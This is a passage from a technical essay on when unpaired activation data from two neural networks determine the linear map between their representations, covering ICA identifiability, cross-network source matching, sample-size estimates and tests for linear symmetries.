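The second step is to find the rotation that makes the outputs independent. A common guide is excess kurtosis, which is E[z⁴] − 3 for a variable z with mean 0 and variance 1. It is 0 for a Gaussian and positive for distributions with more extreme values than a Gaussian. If independent sources s₁ and s₂ and their combination g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ all have variance 1, the excess kurtosis of the combination is g₁⁴ times that of s₁ plus g₂⁴ times that of s₂.

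Suppose both sources follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. With variance 1, each has an excess kurtosis of 3. If the current rotation is wrong by an angle θ, the first output is s₁cosθ + s₂sinθ, and its excess kurtosis is

3(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

The excess kurtosis of the first output is 3 at θ = 0, about 2.63 at 15 degrees, 1.88 at 30 degrees and 1.5 at 45 degrees, then rises back to 3 at 90 degrees. Its maxima are at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, where the first output is s₁, s₂, −s₁ and −s₂. An algorithm that rotates the data until the kurtosis peaks will find the sources, but not their order or signs, because the kurtosis is the same at all four maxima.

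Mixing more sources brings the output closer to a Gaussian. An equal mixture of n such Laplace sources has an excess kurtosis of 3/n, or 0.003 for 1,000 sources. That is smaller than the standard error of about 0.005 we get when estimating the kurtosis of a nearly Gaussian variable from a million independent samples. A search that starts from such a mixture therefore has almost no signal to guide it, even though the theorem guarantees that the right answer is unique.

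One way to make the search manageable is to rotate two coordinates at a time, cycling repeatedly through all the pairs. Each step is then simple, but the computation grows with the square of the dimension (Eriksson, 2004, *Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation*).

Kurtosis can also miss a source that Comon's theorem covers, because some non-Gaussian distributions have an excess kurtosis of 0. Kurtosis is one of a series of quantities called cumulants. The second cumulant is the variance, the third measures asymmetry, and the fourth, for a variable with variance 1, is the excess kurtosis. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, show that after whitening, the cumulants of a given order determine the directions of independent sources if and only if at most one source has a zero cumulant of that order.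 Only a Gaussian has zero cumulants at every order from some point on, so a non-Gaussian source with finite moments must have a nonzero cumulant at some higher order. But higher cumulants are harder to estimate, because they depend more on rare, extreme values.

### Extra coordinates and noise

A network may use a 1,000-dimensional activation space to represent only 300 sources. The matrix A then has more rows than columns, and the activations lie in a 300-dimensional subspace that we can find from their covariance. Within that subspace, the problem is the same as before. Eriksson and Visa Koivunen proved that a linear map can recover the sources if and only if the columns of A are linearly independent and at most one source is Gaussian. They also removed Comon's requirement that the sources have finite variance.

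If Gaussian noise is added to the activations, so that x = As + ε, the covariance becomes AAᵀ plus the noise covariance, and ordinary whitening no longer reduces A to a rotation. Cumulants above second order are unaffected, because they are zero for Gaussian noise. *Provable ICA with Unknown Gaussian Noise* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2012) replaces whitening with "quasi-whitening", which works without knowing the noise covariance. The paper's algorithm recovers A to any chosen accuracy, and the time and number of samples it needs grow polynomially with the dimension.

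Their guarantee assumes that every source has negative excess kurtosis, meaning a smaller fourth moment than a Gaussian with the same variance. Rare features have large positive excess kurtosis, about 95 for a feature that is 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 otherwise. The guarantee as stated therefore doesn't cover the kind of feature that sparse autoencoders are trained to find, although the argument that Gaussian noise doesn't change the higher cumulants still applies.

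Noise also limits what we can learn about the sources. Pandeva and Forré (2022), in *Multi-View Independent Component Analysis with Shared and Individual Sources*, consider noise that is added to each source before mixing, so that x = A(s + ε). Unmixing can then recover only s + ε. They prove that the data still determine A, the distribution of each source and the variance of the noise, provided that no source is the sum of a Gaussian variable and another variable independent of it.

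To see why this condition matters, suppose a source is the sum of a Laplace variable and a Gaussian with variance 0.5, and the noise also has variance 0.5. The data would have the same distribution if the source were purely Laplace and the noise had variance 1. The data determine the source's direction in both cases, but not its distribution.

*Deconvolution with unknown noise distribution is possible for multivariate signals* (2020) extends identifiability, under additional assumptions, to noise with independent coordinates and an unknown, possibly non-Gaussian distribution.

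### More sources than coordinates

Under superposition, A has more columns than rows, a setting statisticians call overcomplete ICA. Identifying the sources' directions and recovering their values are then separate problems. Eriksson and Koivunen proved that A is still identifiable if every source is non-Gaussian and no two of its columns lie on the same line. Storing two features in the single number f₁ − f₂ violates the second condition, because in one dimension all columns lie on the same line. With two or more coordinates, there is no upper limit on the number of sources, though Eriksson suggests that the practical limit depends on how quickly sums of many sources become Gaussian.

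Even if A is known, an activation may not determine the source values. Let A have columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The sources (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give the activation (1, 1), so no function of the activation can always recover the sources. But one explanation may be more probable. If each source is independently 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 otherwise, (0, 0, 1) is 99 times as likely as (1, 1, 0).

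This calculation requires the distributions of the sources as well as their directions. Eriksson shows that the data determine both if A satisfies a rank condition and the sources are non-Gaussian, with finite variance and characteristic functions that are never zero. With p coordinates, the rank condition generally holds for up to p(p + 1)(p + 2)/6 sources. Ten coordinates would allow 220 sources, and the 2,304 coordinates of Gemma 2 2B would allow about 2 billion, far more than the number of latents in any SAE discussed earlier.

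A single Gaussian source does not prevent A from being identified when A is invertible, but it can when A is overcomplete. Wang and Seigal give an example in which the matrix with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) produces the same distribution as the matrix with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2). Only the third source is Gaussian in each case. The first two columns agree, as the classical theorem requires, and only the Gaussian source's direction is undetermined.

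They also show that a typical matrix A is fully identifiable even with one Gaussian source if it has at most p(p − 1)/2 columns, but not if it has more than p(p − 1)/2 + 1. For p = 2,304 coordinates, the limit is about 2.65 million sources. The algorithm in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) has its own limit of p(p + 1)/2 sources, which is nearly the same number.

These results partly offset the difficulty that superposition causes for alignment, because each network's own data could still determine its feature directions even where no alignment map exists. A laboratory could then transfer labels from one network's directions to the other's if it had a way to match them.

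### Sources that are not fully independent

Exact independence is a strong assumption. Mesters and Zwiernik (2022) point out in *Non-Independent Components Analysis* that there may be no linear map that turns the data into independent components. In one of their examples, a common factor τ scales all the sources, so that sᵢ = τηᵢ, where the ηᵢ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and τ is positive and independent of them. In a network, this could happen if some tokens produced large values for every feature and others produced small ones.

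Suppose τ is 1 or 3 with equal probability. The sources are uncorrelated, but E[s₁²s₂²] = E[τ⁴] = 41, whereas independence would require it to equal E[s₁²]E[s₂²] = 25. Large values tend to occur together, so Comon's theorem does not apply. Mesters and Zwiernik prove that A can still be identifiable up to order and sign, because many of the sources' higher moments are zero and most rotations would make those moments nonzero.

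However, non-Gaussianity is no longer enough to identify the sources. If the ηᵢ are Gaussian, each τηᵢ is non-Gaussian, but every rotation still leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the data cannot determine which rotation is correct.

Ribot and colleagues show that independence can be relaxed as far as pairwise mean independence, which requires that E[sᵢ | sⱼ] = E[sᵢ] for every pair of sources. Knowing one source may change the spread of another, but not its average. Under this condition A is generically identifiable, meaning identifiable except in special cases. If the condition fails for even one ordered pair, and nothing else is known about the sources, the cumulants of any single order from the third upward no longer determine A in general.

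The special cases are more common than in ordinary ICA. The third cumulants determine the directions if at most one source has a third cumulant of zero, which rules out most symmetric distributions. The fourth cumulants determine them only if no two sources have the same one. The two Laplace sources meet neither condition. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives mixtures z₁ and z₂ that are dependent, but the average of each is 0 whatever the value of the other. An algorithm that checks for full independence can tell these mixtures from the true sources, but one that checks only for mean independence can't. Assuming only mean independence can still be worthwhile, since Ribot and colleagues found in simulations that enforcing full independence can make the estimates worse when the sources are not independent.

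Mean independence rules out correlated features. If texts about dogs were more often in French than other texts, the average value of the "French" feature would depend on the "dog" feature, and the condition would fail.

Another way to relax the assumption is to let the data come from several populations, each with its own mixing matrix and independent sources. Activations on computer code and on news stories might differ in this way. *Identifiability from Moments in Independent Component Analysis Mixture Models* (Semnani, Usevich and Robeva, 2026) proves that the moments of the combined data up to order five generically determine each population's size, its mixing matrix and the moments of its sources up to the same order. For data with n coordinates, this holds for up to roughly n³/120 populations when n is large. However, a vector with 1,000 coordinates has about 8 trillion distinct fifth-order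 moments, which is too many to use in full when computing the answer.

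## How can sources recovered separately in two networks be matched?

If the conditions of Comon's theorem hold, each laboratory can run ICA on its own activations to get a list of source directions and the value of every source on every stored activation. But ICA does not determine the order or signs of the sources, so the fifth source on one list could correspond to any source on the other, with either sign. Two lists of three sources can be paired in 3! × 2³ = 48 ways. For 1,000 sources, the number of ways has more than 2,800 digits.

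Without shared inputs, the laboratories can still compare how each source is distributed, even though they can't check which sources take high values together. If each list has exactly one source that is active on 10% of tokens, those two are natural candidates for a match, provided both sets of documents come from the same population. Sturma and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm and proved conditions under which it finds the right correspondence.

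### Related variables with independent errors

Sturma and colleagues wanted to study causes and effects among latent variables, so their model lets the variables influence one another. Each latent variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an error term of its own, and the causal links form no loops. If z collects the latent variables, s the error terms and K the weights, then

z = Kz + s, and so z = (I − K)⁻¹s,

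where I is the identity matrix. A network that represents z linearly has activations x = Gz for some matrix G. This gives x = As with A = G(I − K)⁻¹, which is the linear model from before with the error terms as its latent sources. The latent variables may be correlated, but the error terms must be independent, because they are what ICA recovers.

For example, let z₁ measure how formal a text is and z₂ how long its sentences are, with z₁ = s₁ and z₂ = 0.5z₁ + s₂. If the first network represents these variables along the directions g₁ and g₂, its activation is

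g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ = (g₁ + 0.5g₂)s₁ + g₂s₂.

Because formal texts also tend to have longer sentences, ICA finds g₁ + 0.5g₂ instead of g₁. This does not change the alignment map. If the second network uses the directions h₁ and h₂, ICA finds h₁ + 0.5h₂ and h₂ in that network. A linear map that sends g₁ + 0.5g₂ to h₁ + 0.5h₂ and g₂ to h₂ must also send g₁ to h₁, so a label for formality is still transferred to the right direction.

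The model suits graded variables better than features that are either on or off. Suppose every text that mentions a dog also mentions an animal, as do 20% of the other texts. The best linear prediction of "animal" from "dog" is then 0.2 + 0.8 × dog. Its error is always 0 for texts that mention a dog, but 0.8 or −0.2 for the rest, so the error depends on "dog". Treating "animal" as the cause doesn't help, because the error then depends on "animal". A text that mentions no animal never mentions a dog, while a text that mentions an animal may or may not.

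Latent variables can again be shared or private. Private variables may depend on shared ones, but not the other way round. If c stands for the shared sources, p for the first network's private sources and q for the second's, the two activations are

x = A_c c + A_p p and y = B_c c + B_q q,

and all the entries of c, p and q are independent of one another. Timilsina and colleagues consider this overly stringent for anyone who only wants the shared subspace, since it also restricts the private sources.

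Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures*, drop the independence assumption and allow any correlations among the latent variables, but they require the mixing matrix to be the same in every data set. Like Sturma and colleagues, they use unpaired data. Only the scale of each variable differs between their data sets, and they recover the mixing matrix from the covariances alone. For ten variables, their guarantee uses 715 data sets, although they found that far fewer often suffice. One network run on many collections of text might meet these conditions, but two networks with different coordinates do not.

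### Two conditions and three steps

Sturma and colleagues give every source mean 0 and variance 1 and then impose two conditions. Condition C1, on the source distributions, requires that no source be constant or have a symmetric distribution, meaning one that stays the same when the source changes sign. It also requires that no two sources, including private sources of different networks, have the same distribution, even after one of them changes sign.

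Condition C2 requires the columns of each network's matrix G to be linearly independent (full column rank), which rules out superposition. Because I − K is invertible, the columns of A and B are then linearly independent too.

Their Algorithm 1 uses only the marginal distribution of each network. It first runs ICA separately in each network, using as few sources as possible and scaling each to variance 1. It then matches as many sources as possible one-to-one across the networks, pairing only those with the same distribution and flipping signs where necessary, and treats the matched sources as shared. Finally, it builds one mixing matrix for both networks. Each shared source gets one column containing its direction in each network, while each private source gets a column with zeros for the network that lacks it.

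According to their Theorem 3.1, if C1 and C2 hold, this procedure finds the correct number of shared sources, and the directions and distributions of all the sources, up to order and sign. Each shared source has the same sign in both networks. This determines the joint distribution of x and y, even though nobody has observed the two together.

The remaining ambiguity, which is whether to flip the signs of both aᵢ and bᵢ, doesn't affect the alignment map, because if the map sends aᵢ to bᵢ, it also sends −aᵢ to −bᵢ. When there are private sources, the first network's activation determines B_c c, the shared part of the second network's activation, but carries no information about B_q q, the private part, because q is independent of everything in the first network.

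### Why the correspondence is unique

The first part of the proof is ordinary ICA. C1 rules out Gaussian sources, because every Gaussian is symmetric about its mean. C2 makes the mixing invertible on the subspace the activations occupy. Each network's marginal therefore determines its sources up to order and sign.

Suppose a source u from the first list and a source v from the second have the same distribution. Up to sign, u is some true source sᵢ and v is some true source sⱼ. If i and j were different, two different sources would have the same distribution, possibly after a sign change, which C1 forbids. Therefore u and v are the same source, which is shared because it occurs in both networks. Conversely, every shared source is on both lists and has a match. So the algorithm finds all the shared sources and no others.

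The asymmetry of the sources determines the signs. If u were sᵢ and v were −sᵢ, they could have the same distribution only if sᵢ were symmetric, which C1 also rules out.

The requirements rule out constant sources, which disappear from the data when we subtract the mean, and symmetric sources, whose signs we can't determine. In the earlier example, B has columns (0, 2) and (1, 3). If s₁ were symmetric, we could replace (0, 2) with (0, −2) without changing the distribution of y. The resulting map might translate "more French" in one network into "less French" in the other. With n symmetric sources that all have different distributions, 2ⁿ maps fit equally well.

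The matching step could also work under superposition, because it needs only the directions and distributions of the sources, which overcomplete ICA can provide. If the sources also satisfy C1, the argument above still applies, so we can match each direction in one network to its counterpart in the other.

Noise is a more difficult problem because the model assumes there is none. If one network represents a source with more noise than the other does, ICA may recover the right direction in both networks but find different distributions, in which case the shared source has no exact match.

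Sturma and colleagues also recover the causal links, which takes further assumptions. In the example with formality and sentence length, a coordinate that equals 2z₂ can be written in terms of the sources as s₁ + 2s₂, and one that equals 3z₂ as 1.5s₁ + 3s₂. Their rows in the mixing matrix, (1, 2) and (1.5, 3), are proportional. Sturma and colleagues use proportional rows to find coordinates that depend on the same single shared variable. They require at least two such coordinates for each shared variable and assume that rows are never proportional by coincidence.

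They argue that this is realistic in cell biology, where many genes have highly specialized functions. A neural network would need neurons that each respond to only one shared variable, and rotating the activation space would generally destroy this property. The laboratories can skip this stage because the alignment map depends only on the matched sources.

### An example with three sources

Skewness measures the asymmetry of a distribution. For a source with mean 0 and variance 1, it is E[s³], and it changes sign when the source does. Consider three shared sources:

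| Source, before standardizing | Skewness |
|---|---|
| Binary, active 10% of the time | 2.67 |
| Exponential | 2 |
| Gamma with shape 4 | 1 |

The standardized binary source equals 3 when active and −1/3 otherwise, so its skewness is 0.1 × 27 − 0.9 × 1/27, or about 2.67.

Suppose ICA returns directions a₁, a₂ and a₃ in the first network, for sources with skewness 2, −2.67 and 1, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ in the second, for sources with skewness −1, 2 and 2.67. By absolute skewness, a₁ can only match b₂, a₂ can only match b₃, and a₃ can only match b₁. The skewness has opposite signs in the last two pairs, so the alignment map sends a₁ to b₂, a₂ to −b₃ and a₃ to −b₁. Of the 48 possible correspondences, only this one matches all three skewness values. The algorithm compares whole distributions, so it could also distinguish two sources with the same skewness but different shapes.

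Standardizing the sources removes some differences that might have helped match them. An exponential source with mean 5 has exactly the same standardized distribution as one with mean 1, so a network with two exponential sources violates C1 whatever their means. Binary sources that are active at different frequencies remain distinguishable unless the two frequencies add up to 100%. For example, a source that is active 90% of the time has a standardized value of 1/3 when active and −3 otherwise, which is the mirror image of a source that is active 10% of the time. ICA doesn't determine signs, so it can't distinguish the two.

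Suppose we add a second binary source that is active 10% of the time, so that one represents "French" and the other "dog". Each list then contains two sources with identical distributions apart from sign. The exponential and gamma sources still have unique matches, but we can pair the binary sources in two ways, and both fit perfectly. We know the two directions in each network, but not which of the second network's directions represents "French". If k sources had the same distribution, there would be k! ways to pair them.

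### Why no method can break a tie

Sturma and colleagues show in Proposition C.1 that when two shared sources have the same distribution, swapping them in one domain leaves every domain's marginal unchanged. No algorithm can therefore determine from the marginals alone how to match these sources across domains.

The earlier matrix A has columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), and B has columns (0, 2) and (1, 3). We assume that s₁ and s₂ are independent with the same distribution. Exchanging the columns of B gives a matrix B′. Applying B′ to (s₁, s₂) is the same as applying B to (s₂, s₁), which has the same distribution as B applied to (s₁, s₂). The second network's marginal is therefore unchanged, and so is the first's, because A is the same. But the alignment map is now B′A⁻¹, with rows (1, −1) and (3, −1). It sends the activation (4, 1) to (3, 11), whereas the true map sends it to (1, 9). Both maps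 fit the two marginals exactly, so even unlimited unpaired data cannot be used to tell which is correct.

Ties that involve private sources can also cause wrong matches. If a private source in the first network has the same distribution as a shared source, we can exchange the two in that network, which makes the private source appear to be the counterpart of the second network's shared source. If a private source in one network has the same distribution as a private source in the other, the algorithm wrongly matches them as a single shared source. A tie between two private sources of the same network is harmless because neither has a counterpart. C1 is therefore slightly stronger than the alignment requires.

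A laboratory can detect some of these ties in its own data. When a shared source is tied with any other source, at least one network's list contains two sources with the same distribution. A tie between private sources in different networks can't be detected this way. Suppose one network has a source for rhyming verse and the other has a source for tabs in computer code, each active on exactly 1% of tokens. The marginals would be the same as if both networks represented one shared source. C1 assumes this doesn't happen, and a laboratory cannot test that part of C1 with unpaired data.

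### Matching estimated distributions

Two finite samples of the same source differ slightly, so Sturma and colleagues compare sources with the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. A sample's distribution function gives, for every number t, the fraction of its values that are at most t. The test measures the largest gap between the two samples' distribution functions and rejects the hypothesis that the sources have the same distribution if this gap is too large to be due to chance.

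Sturma and colleagues compare each source in one domain with every source in the others, once with its original sign and once with its sign reversed. They apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Two networks with five sources each require 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 tests.

This procedure treats two sources as compatible when the test finds no difference between them. With too few samples, the test may miss even large differences. The Bonferroni correction makes this more likely because it raises the difference needed to reject a match, but it also makes the test less likely to reject correct matches by chance.

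A source counts as shared only if it has a match in every domain, so adding domains reduces the risk of falsely declaring a source shared. Sturma and colleagues prove that this risk falls exponentially with the number of domains. The two laboratories would benefit from a third network, provided its documents came from the same population as theirs.

Sturma and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations. For each setting, they generated 1,000 random models with three shared latent variables and two private ones per domain. They divided 30 observed coordinates equally among two or three domains and drew between 1,000 and 25,000 samples from each. With three domains rather than two, the algorithm found fewer of the shared sources, especially when samples were small, but was much less likely to report too many. The median error in the shared directions fell as the sample size grew.

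They also ran simulations in which some sources had the same distribution, which violates C1, and concluded that their algorithm needs the condition. They describe the simulations as a proof of concept. The simulations used only five sources per domain, so they provide little evidence of how the method would perform on thousands of features.

### How many samples a match needs

The sample sizes below are the author's own calculations, not results from Sturma and colleagues. With N independent samples from each network, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects a common distribution at the 5% level when the gap exceeds about 1.358√(2/N). A gap of D therefore reaches the threshold when

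N = 2(1.358/D)².

The three sources in the example are easy to tell apart. The hardest step is determining the sign of the gamma source, whose distribution function differs from that of its mirror image by at most 0.133. About 210 samples are enough for this difference to reach the threshold.

Detecting a gap of 0.01 takes about 37,000 samples per network, and detecting a gap of 0.001 takes about 3.7 million. These figures are optimistic. When the true gap equals the threshold, the test may miss it almost half the time. Tokens from the same document also tend to resemble one another, so a million stored activations amount to fewer than a million independent samples. Finally, the test treats the ICA outputs as exact, although each contains traces of other sources.

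Large dictionaries require many more comparisons. Two sets of 16,384 features form about 268 million pairs, or 537 million tests counting both signs. A Bonferroni correction for this many tests raises the constant from 1.358 to about 3.45. The number of samples required then rises to about 240,000 for a gap of 0.01 and 24 million for a gap of 0.001.

For sources that are exactly on or off, the test can reject a correct match at any sample size. Each laboratory standardizes its sources using its own estimates of the mean and variance. If one finds a source active on 10.0% of tokens and the other finds the same source active on 10.1%, "off" becomes −0.333 for the first laboratory and −0.335 for the second. Between these two values, one distribution function is 0 and the other is about 0.9. More data brings the values closer together, but the gap between the functions stays at about 0.9 unless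 the laboratories' estimates agree exactly.

It would be better to compare the frequencies of such sources directly, which also requires fewer samples when features are rare. To distinguish a feature active on 1% of tokens from one active on 1.1%, a direct comparison at the 5% significance level needs about 80,000 independent samples per network. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need 3.7 million for the same gap of 0.001, even if the "off" values lined up perfectly.

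Frequency alone still could not match a whole dictionary. If 16,384 features had frequencies spread evenly between 0 and 1%, neighboring frequencies would differ by only about 0.00006 percentage points. Telling two neighbors apart near the middle of that range would take roughly 100 billion independent samples per network, before correcting for multiple tests. Graded features also differ in how strongly they respond when active, which could separate some neighbors with far less data.

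## Can the linear map be recovered without independent sources?

Sturma and colleagues match sources one at a time, so they need sources that ICA can separate. But translating activations requires only the alignment map M, which can be unique even when the sources depend on each other. Gulrajani and Hashimoto worked out conditions for this while studying domain adaptation, where researchers use labelled data of one kind to help classify unlabelled data of another kind. If they can find the linear map that carries the unlabelled data onto the labelled data, they can reuse a classifier trained on the labelled data.

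### Uniqueness means having no linear symmetry

If two invertible matrices T₁ and T₂ both map the distribution of x to that of y, then T₂T₁⁻¹ is a linear symmetry of y. Conversely, if S is a linear symmetry of y, then SM fits the two marginals as well as M does. M is therefore identifiable exactly when the identity is the only linear symmetry of y.

Whether M is identifiable depends only on the joint distribution of the sources, not on the mixing matrices by which each network represents them. This is because, if y = Bs with B invertible, S is a symmetry of y exactly when B⁻¹SB is a symmetry of s.

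The linear map can be recovered for the "dog" and "animal" features, even though they broke the assumptions of ICA. Suppose 10% of texts mention a dog, 18% mention only other animals, and 72% mention no animal. The activations in each network then form three points with those weights. A linear map that carries one distribution onto the other must send each point to the point with the same weight. Once we subtract the mean, two of these points are enough to fix a linear map of the plane, so only one map fits. If the first two weights were both 14%, a second map that swaps those two points would also fit.

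Restricting the search to linear maps is essential. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* that, under mild conditions, every continuous distribution has symmetries if nonlinear maps are allowed. For example, if a source s is exponential with mean 1, replacing s with −ln(1 − e⁻ˢ) turns small values into large ones but leaves the distribution unchanged. They restore uniqueness for nonlinear maps by using a single pair of matching samples and assuming that each input coordinate affects only some output coordinates, in a suitable pattern.

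### From second moments to third moments

The covariance is enough if we already know that M is orthogonal, meaning a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. We then only have to rule out orthogonal symmetries. An orthogonal symmetry S leaves the covariance matrix Σ unchanged, so SΣ = ΣS. If v is an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue λ, then

ΣSv = SΣv = λSv,

so Sv is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. If all the eigenvalues are different, Sv must be v or −v. If the data are also distributed asymmetrically along v, Sv can't be −v. When this holds for every eigenvector, S is the identity. In practice, we could match the principal directions of the two networks in order of variance and use the asymmetry to fix their signs.

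However, ordinary training does not guarantee that M is orthogonal. Whitening both sets of activations would make the map between them orthogonal, but it would also make every covariance eigenvalue equal to 1, removing the differences in variance that we used to match the directions.

Gulrajani and Hashimoto therefore turn to third moments. For whitened activations z, these form a three-dimensional table with entries E[zᵢzⱼzₖ]. We can write the table as a sum of simpler tables, one for each of several unit vectors a₁, a₂, and so on:

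E[zᵢzⱼzₖ] = Σᵣ wᵣ aᵣᵢ aᵣⱼ aᵣₖ.

Here aᵣᵢ is coordinate i of aᵣ, and we choose the sign of each vector so that its weight wᵣ is positive. The map is unique if three conditions hold:

- There is only one such decomposition, apart from the order of its terms.
- No two weights are equal.
- The table has full rank, which means that the third moments involve every direction of the activation space.

Applying a symmetry S to the data leaves the table unchanged but replaces each vector aᵣ in its decomposition with Saᵣ, keeping the same weight wᵣ. Since the decomposition is unique and the weights all differ, Saᵣ must equal aᵣ for every r. The vectors aᵣ span the whole space, so S is the identity. If the table has a lower rank k, the same argument shows that S fixes every vector in a subspace of at least k dimensions.

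For independent sources, the weights are the absolute skewness values. The three sources in the earlier example, with skewness 2.67, 2 and 1, meet the conditions. Two sources with equal skewness but different shapes violate them even though the map is still unique, so the third-moment condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is also stricter than the condition Ribot and colleagues need to find directions in a single network from third cumulants. Their condition allows two sources to have the same nonzero skewness because the order of the sources doesn't matter in their problem.

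The third-moment argument doesn't assume that the sources are independent. Gulrajani and Hashimoto apply it to a model of text in which each document has one topic, which determines how likely each word is. They conclude that the map is unique if no two topics are equally common. But the moments here are computed from three words in the same document, so they contain more information than the distribution of single words. The two laboratories could use similar information only if they had recorded which activations came from the same document.

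The table is hard to decompose, and it would also be very large for a real network. With 2,304 coordinates, as in Gemma 2 2B, it would have about 2 billion distinct entries.

### Testing for symmetries with CERTIFY

Gulrajani and Hashimoto's CERTIFY algorithm tests for linear symmetries without computing third moments. It needs an alignment algorithm that takes two data sets and returns an orthogonal map, but it doesn't matter how that algorithm works. The test uses only one network's activations:

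1. Whiten the activations, so that any linear symmetry becomes orthogonal, and split them into several parts.
2. Set one part aside, and apply a random orthogonal matrix R to another.
3. Run the alignment algorithm from the part set aside to the transformed part.
4. Multiply the resulting map by R⁻¹ to get a matrix T. If the algorithm recovered R, T is close to the identity. Record the largest distance between a column of T and the same column of the identity.
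5. Repeat with the remaining parts and new random matrices, and let ε be the largest distance recorded.

With high probability, no symmetry then moves any vector of length 1 by more than 2ε√d, where d is the number of coordinates.

Suppose the data had a symmetry S. Applying R to the data would then give the same distribution as applying RS, so the alignment algorithm could not distinguish the two. T would be as likely to send a coordinate vector e near Se as near e. If T sends e to within ε of e more than half the time, it must also send e to within ε of Se more than half the time. Sometimes it must do both at once, so e and Se are at most 2ε apart. If T sends e to within ε of e in all five of five repetitions, we can be 95% confident that it does so more than half the time, because otherwise the probability of five successes would be at most 1/32.

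Gulrajani and Hashimoto tried the test on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. They kept the 32 principal components with the most variance, which made up 74% of the total. For images scaled to length 1, CERTIFY showed that any two linear maps that fit would send the same image to points at most 0.56 apart. This was slightly more than 0.51, the median distance from an image to the nearest image of a different digit, so one map could still have sent an image to the point where the other sent a different digit. With a million images, most of them slightly distorted copies of the originals, the bound fell to 0.16, so for practical purposes the distribution of these images has no linear symmetry.

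A large bound can also come from too little data or a poor alignment algorithm, so it does not prove that a symmetry exists. The factor √d makes the test harder for language models. The columns of T would have to be about 8.5 times as accurate to give the same bound for 2,304 coordinates as for 32. Some networks' activations may also be close to symmetric. Syrota and colleagues note that some common training losses push representations towards distributions that every rotation leaves unchanged.

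### Disagreement between restarts

An easier check is to run an alignment algorithm several times from different random starting points and compare the maps. If two clearly different maps match the distributions equally well, unpaired data cannot show which one is correct.

Gulrajani and Hashimoto use this idea to estimate how well a classifier will work on unlabelled data. They use each map to send the data to the labelled domain, then label them with the classifier trained there. If one of the maps is correct, the error of any new classifier is at most the original classifier's error plus the new classifier's largest disagreement with any one map's labels. They call this estimate Worst-case Over Maps (WOMP). In practice they compute it from the maps found in a few restarts rather than from every map that fits, so it is not a guarantee.

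One test of WOMP used two collections of handwritten digits and three kinds of model. Of 16 trained copies of each kind, it kept the eight that matched the distributions best. Across the three kinds, how closely the distributions matched was unrelated to accuracy, but WOMP ranked the three kinds correctly. In another test, on photographs and drawings, training a classifier to minimize the WOMP estimate reduced the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy from 0.24 to 0.04.

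Most of these models were nonlinear, but the two laboratories could make the same comparison with linear maps. Agreement between restarts would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because the same algorithm might return the same wrong map every time.

### When each network also has private sources

An invertible map between the whole activation spaces requires both networks to represent the same sources. Timilsina and colleagues drop this requirement. They allow each network to have private sources, p in the first and q in the second, which may depend on the shared sources c and on each other.

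The method searches for two matrices, Q₁ and Q₂, such that Q₁x and Q₂y have the same distribution. Each matrix has one row per shared source. Both projections must have identity covariance, since otherwise sending every activation to zero would give a perfect match. To compare the distributions, the method trains a small network, called a discriminator, to predict which data set each projected vector came from, and adjusts Q₁ and Q₂ to make those predictions fail.

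A perfect match can still be wrong in two ways. First, the projections may include private sources. For example, if the private sources p and q have the same distribution, projecting the first network onto p and the second onto q gives a perfect match between unrelated quantities. Second, the projections may contain only shared sources but express them in different coordinates, so that Q₁x = Θ₁c and Q₂y = Θ₂c with Θ₁ ≠ Θ₂.

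Timilsina and colleagues rule out the first error with an assumption they call modality variability. Suppose the two networks share one source, c, and each has one private source, p for the first and q for the second. If we plot the first network's sources with c on one axis and p on the other, the points whose projected value lies in a given interval form a stripe. The stripe is parallel to the p axis only if the projection ignores p. The same is true of the second network, with q in place of p.

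If the two projections have the same distribution, the stripes for any given interval must have the same probability in both networks. Modality variability requires that, for any pair of stripes that runs in other directions and contains some of the data, scaling both stripes by some factor gives them different probabilities. With more sources, each stripe becomes a block that extends without limit in as many dimensions as there are private sources.

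The assumption in effect requires the private sources to make the two joint distributions differ in every way that a linear projection could detect. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it directly excludes the projections that would produce a false match. It is still less restrictive than requiring all the sources to be independent.

### The same coordinates in both networks

The first part of their Theorem 1 shows that any solution recovers the shared subspace if modality variability holds, the columns of each mixing matrix are linearly independent, and the covariance matrix of c has full rank.

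That leaves the question of whether Θ₁ = Θ₂. Since Θ₁c and Θ₂c have the same distribution, Θ₁⁻¹Θ₂ is a linear symmetry of c. Gulrajani and Hashimoto's criterion therefore applies again, but only to the shared sources. Theorem 1 gives two alternative conditions under which the only symmetry is the identity:

- **(a)** The shared sources are independent and non-Gaussian.
- **(b)** The shared sources may depend on each other, but their possible values fill a box. With two sources, this means that c₁ can take any value from −a₁ to a₁ and c₂ any value from −a₂ to a₂, in every combination.

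Both cases require that no shared source has a symmetric distribution and that no two shared sources have the same distribution after one is rescaled. The proof for (a) also assumes that every shared source has nonzero excess kurtosis, but the Darmois–Skitovich theorem gives the same result without that assumption.

The proof for (b) is geometric. A symmetry must map the box onto itself, so it can only reverse axes or swap them, with some rescaling. Reversing an axis would require a symmetric source, and swapping two would require one source to have the same distribution as a rescaled copy of the other.

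A rare feature that is never negative does not fit (b) exactly, because its range is not centered on zero after we subtract its mean. The proof still works, because a linear map that sends a box onto itself also keeps the box's center in place. "Dog" and "animal" do not fit (b) at all, because no text mentions a dog without mentioning an animal, so one corner of the box is missing. Their map is still unique, as we saw, so neither condition is necessary. A laboratory could also run CERTIFY on its projected activations, because Q₁x has a linear symmetry exactly when c does.

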